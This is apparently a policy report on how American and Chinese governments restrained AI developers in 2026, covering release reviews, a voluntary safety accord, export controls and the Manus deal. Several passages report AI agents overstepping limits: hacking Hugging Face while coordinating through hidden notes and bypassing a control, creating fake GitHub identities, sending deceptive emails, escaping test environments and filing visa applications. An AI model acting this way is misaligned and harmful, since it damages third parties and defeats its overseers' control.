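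OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It wrote in its launch announcement that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. A White House official disputed that the government had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

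The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to get permission. But OpenAI says it limited the launch at the government's request, so it did not decide the scope of the release alone. The official also had a reason to avoid the word "approval". Requiring approval for GPT-5.6 would have amounted to the kind of preclearance system that the June 2 order disclaims, and would have raised the question of which law allowed it. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the government's role, because its customers were impatient and it could attribute the delay to Washington.

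### Why OpenAI complied

Several parts of this story rest on a single unnamed source, and the most interesting part, OpenAI's motive, is an inference.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI limited the launch because the government asked | OpenAI's own announcement |
| Two White House offices made the request | An unnamed source, in Axios |
| The government approved the first partners | Axios; OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government |
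| The government cleared the wide release | An unnamed source, in Axios; the White House denies it |
| OpenAI feared an export order like Anthropic's | Inference from the timing and from OpenAI's stated reason |

OpenAI said it accepted the limits because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". If the request had been purely optional, OpenAI could have reached everyone sooner by ignoring it and launching fully that Friday. Its explanation makes sense only if it expected a refusal to delay the release or make it less certain.

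OpenAI had just seen Anthropic receive an export letter within hours of being asked to withdraw two models. Less than two weeks later, with Fable 5 still offline, Lutnick was asking Altman about GPT-5.6, and Altman would have had the letter in mind even if Lutnick didn't mention it.

The comparison between the companies is imperfect because officials asked them for different things. Anthropic would have had to switch off products that customers were already using, based on a call that, by its account, gave no details. OpenAI only had to postpone part of a launch, after a month of meetings with the same government. A company might well refuse the first request and accept the second even if it did not fear export law.

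OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate. It wrote that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, and a company that defied officials in June could expect little say in the framework they were writing for August. Waiting also hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than usual, because Fable 5, a leading rival product, did not return until July 1. OpenAI's cooperation also predated the order against Anthropic, since it was already in regular contact with officials about GPT-5.6.

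The letter to Anthropic is probably still why OpenAI accepted a much narrower release than the staggered one it had expected. This is a judgement about motive, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor Axios' reports mention a threat, or any change that the government's testers wanted in the model or its safeguards. The documented effect of the request is that most customers had to wait while CAISI and OpenAI did more testing.

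Google said on July 21 that it had also given government officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Developers were therefore submitting models while officials were still working out the rules for submission.

### The framework nobody published

On August 4, three days after the order's deadline, the White House briefed AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final. The administration did not tell the public or most of the industry what was in it, and had no plans to.

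Outsiders know the framework only through press reports and people familiar with the briefing. By these accounts, it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. These terms are looser than the order's, which covered only models that passed a measured threshold for hacking ability. They could extend the framework to other dangers, such as biological weapons, or let officials argue that almost any leading model qualifies.

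Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a version as close as possible to the one they intend to launch. A mixed group of officials reviews it, with no single agency in charge. Officials learn more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model. But a serious flaw is harder to fix at that point, and the developer has usually promised the product to customers, so officials who find a problem have to choose between delaying the launch and letting the model launch with the flaw.

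A review just before launch also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, they used these notes to share partial attacks and divide up the work.

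According to Axios reporting that Nolan cites, the framework requires a model under review to stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and allows the developer's employees only limited use of it. This could be a real constraint on companies that use their best unreleased models for their own research. The secure environment is also a sensible precaution against accidents by the testers. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

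Open models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan notes that this excludes the models that worry Washington most, which Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release for anyone to download. A voluntary American process was unlikely to reach those companies anyway. The exclusion matters more for American open models, because nobody can recall them after release, so a check beforehand is the last chance to prevent misuse.

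Smaller developers and those that publish their weights escape the review, which may help them catch up, but they fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Some were not sure whether they could submit a model, and developers cannot plan for rules they cannot read. The framework may also favour large companies through the choice of trusted partners, since a bank or security firm that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has an advantage. It is too early to tell how much business this will affect.

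Critics with quite different politics attacked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" that was becoming more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, did not want the national security agencies to run that oversight out of public view.

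The case for keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable. Publishing the test would reveal to foreign governments which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But these reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. Officials could publish how long the review lasts, which agencies are involved, and how they choose partners without revealing any test questions.

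The secrecy also makes it harder to know whether participation is voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray predicted in June that a voluntary scheme with broad participation would tend to become an expected standard, and that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure. In July, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that BIS had tools to use against developers outside the process, which gave those developers a reason to join apart from reputation.

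### The September accord

By late September, five weeks before the midterm elections, the public had reasons beyond jailbreaks to worry about AI. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

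On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI. Microsoft, which had attended the August briefing, did not sign, and neither did Amazon. The accord's name comes from another order Trump signed that day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the official term also covers ordinary AI.

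The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
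- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers some of what the August framework apparently missed. Its controls apply throughout training and deployment, not only in the last weeks before a launch, and they extend to biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. However, the accord deals with a company's procedures, while the August framework deals with a particular model, so an auditor could find a developer's controls satisfactory even if no one in government had tested its next release.

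Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading developers already had safeguards of the kind the accord describes, and that these do not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The accord's best remedy is outside auditing, because an outside auditor has less reason than the company's staff to assume that an installed control works.

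Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It creates no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

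That summary is fair about the checking. Each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of the company's board reads the audit. Companies hire their own financial auditors too, but American law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and a regulator inspects the firms that audit them. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher mentions a duty to publish the results under the accord. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so the audited companies will have a lot of influence over what the auditors look for.

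### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. One of the three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the defence official who negotiated with Anthropic before the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Michael's job is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic would thus report its failures through a system designed by an official who had called it a security threat, which may make it less candid.

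Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is another vice chair. His agency can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might get into legal trouble, even though the accord is not law.

The task force acted before its first official meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the group's first "action". Its leaders warned all AI companies, without naming a penalty, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". At the meeting on October 15, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on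 AI risks from the President's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The promise about boards is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

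These dates limit what the accord could do for models released in the autumn of 2026. A signatory could launch a model in October or November without an external auditor and not break its word, because it had not yet committed to a date for hiring one. It must have hired an auditor by December 31, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments that the White House published on December 3 also do not require an audit to be finished before a launch, so a developer could meet every deadline and still release a new model in February while its auditor was at work.

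## How China restrains its own AI companies

The Chinese government also restrains its AI companies with export licences, security reviews and private requests. It uses most of these to keep technology and skilled people in the country, not to make AI safer. Separate rules govern how models behave in China.

### The export catalogue and TikTok

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Companies need a licence to export the restricted ones. Steptoe's *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* lists national security, the public interest and environmental protection among the grounds for control, so officials have wide discretion over what to add.

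China's commerce and science ministries revised the catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted on August 28, 2020, for the first time in 12 years. President Trump had recently ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by mid-September. Baker McKenzie counts 23 additions to the restricted list, all effective the same day. One was technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis, which TikTok uses to choose the next video. The revision did not mention TikTok or ByteDance, but the state news agency Xinhua connected two of the additions with the app, according to CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology*.

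Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Xinhua that ByteDance should apply for a licence if it planned to export such technology. Gulf News reported that preliminary approval could take up to 30 days. Even an application filed on the day of the revision might therefore have missed Trump's deadline. ByteDance promised to obey the rule, according to TechNode's *Bytedance to obey China tech export rule as Tiktok sale nears* (2020).

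The Chinese government could now block any sale that included the recommendation algorithm, and TikTok was worth much less without it. It could do this without openly refusing, by delaying the licence. Experts quoted in *China's updated rule on tech exports 'to better protect firms'* (He, 2020) called the new rule "a precise lever". The 2020 sale fell through, though lawsuits in American courts also delayed it, and TikTok's American business did not change hands until January 2026.

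ByteDance needed a licence only to hand over the algorithm. The company could keep running it for American users without one, and the requirement did not affect what the algorithm showed people.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research by itself. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it on December 29, 2025.

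In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with its rules on foreign investment, technology transfer and exports. Meta replied in March that the deal was lawful. Officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing that month and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and cited by Quartz (2026).

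On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited any foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and told the parties to unwind the deal. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons and did not mention Meta. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, traces the decision to security-review measures for foreign investment that took effect in 2021, and thinks it is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

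Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* points out that the commission could have used export controls or antitrust law. It may have avoided export controls because the catalogue did not yet list AI agents. It would also have had to show in an export case that a particular technology had left China, whereas a security review allowed it to undo the whole purchase.

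China's authority over the deal was open to question because the buyer was American and the seller was based in Singapore. The law firm O'Melveny reads the word "project" as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the corporate structure. On that reading, a company cannot escape Chinese review by moving its headquarters if its founders or core technology come from China. A court in Singapore might have disagreed, but the founders were in Beijing, where Chinese authorities could act against them.

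Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, the price Meta had paid. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Manus also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have put it firmly back under Chinese law. In August, Manus warned some users that it would delete whatever they had created since the acquisition.

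By the start of September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was still unsettled, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

The commission never explained what the security risk was. Its concern was almost certainly who owned the technology rather than how the agent behaved, because Manus had served the public for nine months before the sale and kept running afterwards. The commission also said in April that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, and *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders.

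### Private guidance to companies

Chinese officials also give AI companies unpublished instructions. In early March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. The report relied on unnamed sources, and unpublished warnings like this are hard to verify.

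The evidence for guidance about Nvidia's chips is better. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, again from unnamed sources, that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for China. Officials had already discouraged purchases of the H20. Nvidia's sales of that chip were tiny, but the guidance may not be the only reason, since some customers may have decided for themselves that an ageing chip with alleged security flaws was a poor purchase.

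The travel advice protected Chinese know-how, and the chip guidance created customers for Chinese chipmakers. The chip guidance may have slowed some developers, since they were short of computing power, but nobody has reported that officials intended this.

In July 2026 Chinese officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the developer Z.ai and discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The restrictions might also have covered unreleased models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials were also asking companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips from Chinese designs.

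Three months later the government published a draft. The reports had the subjects right, but both proposals were much milder than reported. The draft leaves most foreign use of Chinese models unrestricted and makes it easy for Chinese companies to have chips made abroad. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes lawyers who took part in the consultation and say the final text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account was trying to reassure the industry, but the lawyers' claim is supported by how much milder the draft is than the proposals reported in July.

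### The draft controls of October 2026

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would restrict exports of a longer list of technologies, including AI chip design and the high-speed links in large computing clusters.

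A large model can fall under the draft if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The first figure is the threshold the United States used in 2023 and 2025. The ranking test is new and, unlike a fixed threshold, it rises automatically as models improve. But companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, and developers can disagree about which ten models are best.

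The commerce ministry's test for applying the controls is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers in full.

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, an app or other software | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence |
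| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Under China's proposal, a foreigner who uses a hosted model does not receive an export. Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the opposite position, and no American court decided the question after the June letter to Anthropic. The ministry's proposal also excludes technology that is already public, including weights that developers have released.

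The ministry says the draft is partly about safety. The draft would ban exports of AI systems that generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of those that help find software vulnerabilities. The ministry warns that non-state groups could use such systems to attack critical infrastructure, and says it wants to keep AI under human control.

This is a reasonable aim, but export controls serve it poorly. A Chinese company could still build a restricted hacking model, use it at home and sell access to foreigners over the internet. It could also publish the weights under an automatic licence, and nobody could recall them if they proved dangerous.

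Most of the other AI entries are meant to keep valuable or secret technology in China. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts think the catalogue needs regular updates to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The same draft covers methods of making solar cells.

Companies already have to register before exporting anything on the proposed list. This requirement took effect on October 16 and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). It covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad and deals that put a technology's owner under foreign control. Officials might now learn of a sale like that of Manus before it closes.

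On October 22 the CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released or licensed their models. The announcement calls only for information such as the recipient, the destination and the expected price, and describes no approval step, though some English-language coverage called this clearance. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people outside China had already been using DeepSeek's models for years. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download within days of the draft.

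Public comment on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's leaders wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. The draft favours openness for now, but it would require developers to get a licence where they previously needed none.

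### The rules on how models behave

None of these measures affects how a company trains or tests a model for use in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees much of that. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the requirement to file algorithms for review to December 2021. In 2023 China adopted rules on generative AI that require public chatbots and the models behind them to pass a review that MERICS calls a de facto licence.

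This gives the regulator stronger control over a release than American officials have, because a company that fails the review cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. But much of the review concerns political and other online content, so a model could pass by avoiding forbidden subjects and still be good at hacking. The 2023 rules also do not apply to services offered only abroad.

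China may soon broaden these rules. In early November 2026, officials promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The plans respond partly to the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, so they are closer to safety regulation than anything in the export catalogue. However, they had no timetable, and the planning agency had already promised on July 31 to speed up the AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

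Standards may arrive sooner, because the government can issue them without waiting for the legislature. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that it had produced nearly 200 important AI standards by August. It is hard to tell from that total how many address dangerous capabilities or are binding.

### Tightening and relaxing in private

The catalogue is the easiest of China's export measures to follow because the ministries publish each revision, but they can still relax published controls quickly. On November 7, 2025, the commerce ministry suspended for about a year measures it had announced on October 9, most of them on rare earths, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025).

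The ministry could also tighten the proposed AI controls without changing the text. It says it will normally grant automatic licences as soon as an exporter files, but officials could ask questions or take longer. The registration rule already lets it add other kinds of export "by notice or other means". If it used this power against one company, the notice would resemble an American is-informed letter, and outsiders might never hear of it.

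Anthropic announced its letter within hours, which let outsiders challenge it. Chinese developers rarely give outsiders that chance. DeepSeek and MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters' questions even about a report that was good news for them.

Private guidance may last longest, because officials have no document to withdraw. A researcher whom officials warned in 2025 not to visit the United States cannot look up whether the warning still applies, and so may avoid going long after officials have stopped caring.

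## How long the measures lasted and what ended them

Outsiders cannot tell when unpublished guidance like China's stops applying, but they can date most of the other measures. The table shows the number of days from when each one took effect until it stopped binding the company. For the two still in force, the count runs to December 5, 2026.

| Measure and tool | Imposed | Days in force | Who ended it | Stated reason | Can it return? | What outlived it |
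|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-recovery conditions (export rule) | Dec 30, 1996 | 731 | The Clinton administration | Progress in talks with industry | By a new rule | Few products |
| Reports on large models (executive order) | Oct 30, 2023 | 448 | President Trump | It hindered American dominance in AI | By a new order | Voluntary testing agreements |
| AI Diffusion Rule (export rule) | Jan 13, 2025 | 675, none enforced | BIS, under a new president | "Ill-conceived and counterproductive" | By a new rule | Two technical provisions |
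| Limits on Nvidia's H20 (licence requirement) | Apr 9, 2025 | 96, until officials promised licences | Commerce Department | A trade deal over magnets | By refusing licences | A revenue share |
| Limits on Synopsys's software (is-informed letter) | May 29, 2025 | 34 | BIS | None reported | By a new letter | Nothing |
| Ban on Anthropic and first designation (presidential instruction, § 3252) | Feb 27 and Mar 3, 2026 | 34 and 30 | A federal judge | Unlawful retaliation, no hearing | If an appeal succeeds | Anthropic kept its two limits |
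| Second designation of Anthropic (2018 procurement law) | Mar 3, 2026 | 277 so far | Nobody yet | None | Still in force | Anthropic has kept its two limits |
| Ban on the sale of Manus (Chinese security review) | Apr 27, 2026 | 222 so far | Nobody yet | None | Still in force | Meta has given up the company |
| Limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (is-informed letter) | June 12, 2026 | 18 | The Commerce Secretary | Three undertakings by Anthropic | By a new letter | A new classifier and several promises |
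| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 (request) | June 26, 2026 | 13 | OpenAI, after talks with officials | Further testing | By a new request | No known change to the model |

Eight of these measures have ended, counting the President's ban and the first designation as one. The administration that imposed the measure ended it in four cases, a new administration in two, and a court in one, while Congress ended none. In the eighth case, OpenAI itself ended the limited launch of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

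The measures aimed at a single company lasted 13 to 96 days, excluding the two still in force. The three rules for whole industries lasted 448 to 731 days. A single company can settle with officials in a few meetings, after which one letter ends the measure, whereas an agency has to draft and publish the repeal of a rule. But the second designation of Anthropic has lasted 277 days so far, and ten prominent cases are too few to establish a general pattern. The table would also omit any private letter that a company had quietly obeyed for years.

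### Ways a measure can end

A measure ends fastest when the official who imposed it withdraws it, which requires no vote, hearing or admission that the measure was unlawful. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 30, in which he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either family of models, "including deemed export". Lutnick did not concede in this wording that Commerce had lacked the power to impose the requirement.

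BIS can also suspend a rule. In September 2025 it expanded its restrictions on blacklisted companies to cover their affiliates, and about six weeks later it suspended the expansion for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027. The restrictions will then return automatically unless BIS acts again, so suspending a rule leaves the government with more leverage than repealing it would.

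A narrowing licence leaves the control in force but exempts some customers or uses. Lutnick's letter of June 26 did this for Mythos 5, and the licences for Nvidia's chips did something similar. The exempted customers are usually those whose complaints matter most, such as government agencies and large security companies. This makes the rest of the control easier to maintain, because the customers still restricted have lost their most influential allies.

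A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Revocation is most effective against duties that officials have to keep enforcing, such as the duty to report training runs.

A court can suspend a measure long before it decides the lawsuit. Judge Lin issued her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that it took effect a week later, on April 2, and that the General Services Administration announced the next day that it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its previous status. Lin's final judgment, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), took another five months and vacated the first designation, which cancels it rather than pausing it. An early injunction would be harder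 to get against an export letter, because a company challenging one mostly cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic could rely on in its case.

Congress can end a measure by passing a law, but the President can veto the bill and will usually want to keep a measure that his own officials imposed. The threat of a law can be enough to end a measure, as with the SAFE bill on encryption in 1999.

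A measure can also lapse because nobody enforces it. The AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced for 18 months before its formal repeal. Senator Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, about the press release that began this period. Commerce argued that the press release was only an early step towards repeal. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal but not for the instruction not to enforce the rule. That instruction was final and applied to everyone, so it was itself a rule that Congress could vote to overturn.

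The decision gave Congress little practical power. The President could have vetoed a resolution, and even one that became law could not have made BIS bring any particular case. The rule was still law, so a later administration could in theory have punished exporters for breaking it. They would have had a strong defence, however, because the government had told them it would not enforce the rule.

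### Lawsuits that ended without a ruling

American federal courts decide only live disputes, so if an agency withdraws a measure during a lawsuit, the judge will often dismiss the case as moot. This can let the government avoid a ruling that would limit it in later cases.

The arms manufacturer United States Ordnance sued the State Department over a policy of denying its applications for export licences. It lost in the district court and appealed. In April 2007, after both sides had argued the appeal, the department wrote to the company that it would end the policy in 14 days. The following month, in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal and, with both sides' support, vacated the lower court's decision. Processing of the company's applications resumed, but the court never decided whether the Administrative Procedure Act applies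 to the denial of an arms export licence. A ruling on that question would have mattered to every other exporter.

Defense Distributed, which published files for 3D-printing plastic guns, spent much longer in court. The State Department warned in May 2013 that the company might have exported controlled technical data without permission. The company sued in 2015 and failed to get a preliminary injunction, but the department settled in 2018 and agreed to let it release the files. The company soon returned to court and in November 2020 added the State Department to a second suit. By then the government had issued rules moving control of the files to the Commerce Department.

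In March 2023 the judge in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023) dismissed the claims against the State Department as moot. Commerce now controlled the files, but the company had not sued Commerce. Almost ten years after the first warning, neither suit had produced a final ruling on whether the export controls violated the First Amendment.

Under the doctrine of voluntary cessation, a defendant that changes its conduct in response to a lawsuit can generally avoid a ruling only by making it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. But courts often presume that the government is acting in good faith. The Texas judge also found that the State Department had not been responding to the lawsuit, since it had issued its rule ten months before the company sued and had been working on the change since 2015.

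Legion LegalTech dropped its suit over the June letter, so no judge applied this test to Lutnick's withdrawal of the controls. Legion could have argued that Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose them, whereas United States Ordnance could point to nothing suggesting that the State Department would repeat its conduct. The government could have answered that Lutnick withdrew the controls because of Anthropic's promises, not because of Legion's lawsuit.

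### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders outlive the president who signed them. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how the chance of revocation changes over time. She found that an order is more likely to be revoked when a later president disagrees politically with the one who signed it.

A later paper, *Between Two Fires*, also counts smaller changes. Later orders altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31%, amending 21% and superseding 9%, with some orders changed in more than one of these ways. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress or strong public disapproval.

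The evidence on whether a change of party makes revocation more likely is mixed. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* puts the average annual reversal rate at 7.8% after the White House changed parties and 7.1% when it did not. Later research on nearly 6,500 orders, up to January 2021, counts only revocations in the next presidential term. The average chance of revocation was 11%, and a president from the other party raised it by about 4.5 percentage points. The second method is better suited to political reversals because it leaves out old orders that presidents revoke as housekeeping. In 1986, for example, a single order by President Reagan revoked more than 360 others, most of them obsolete.

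The same research found that presidents eventually revoked 21% of orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of orders that set rules or required reports. A president can easily cancel a reporting rule but cannot make declassified information secret again.

Most executive orders are routine, so these averages are weak evidence of how long the next contested AI order will last. The finding about property and staff is a better guide. It fits Biden's order, though that is only one case: the duty to report disappeared, while the testing institute, which had staff and agreements, survived. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model of another way an order can last, in which a president's action strengthens an interest group that then defends the policy against his successors. Biden's reporting duty required paperwork from developers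 and gave them no obvious benefit, so they had little reason to defend it.

### How long sanctions last

Economic sanctions resemble the export order more closely than most executive orders do, because a government imposes a restriction and offers to lift it if the target changes its conduct. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Most of the sanctions that have ended were short, but a few lasted for decades. The average length of ended sanctions was more than 13 years for those from the 1950s and 2.7 years for those from the 2010s.

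Part of the fall in average duration arises because the averages leave out sanctions still in force. A measure imposed in 2015 could have ended by 2023 only if it lasted eight years or less. The comparison therefore doesn't show that governments now give up sooner.

*International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2023) uses official documents instead of press reports. Of 399 sanctions imposed by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional bodies, more than 73% had ended by 2018. Sanctions with clearly stated conditions for ending them were shorter. Those whose goals changed lasted significantly longer, as did those with more investment in monitoring.

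According to GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a project description from a German research institute, fewer than a third of sanctions cases end with the target fully complying. The rest include partial concessions, negotiated settlements, and cases where the sanctioning government gave up. Felbermayr and colleagues also advise caution about official declarations of success made after many years, because the government's aims may have changed.

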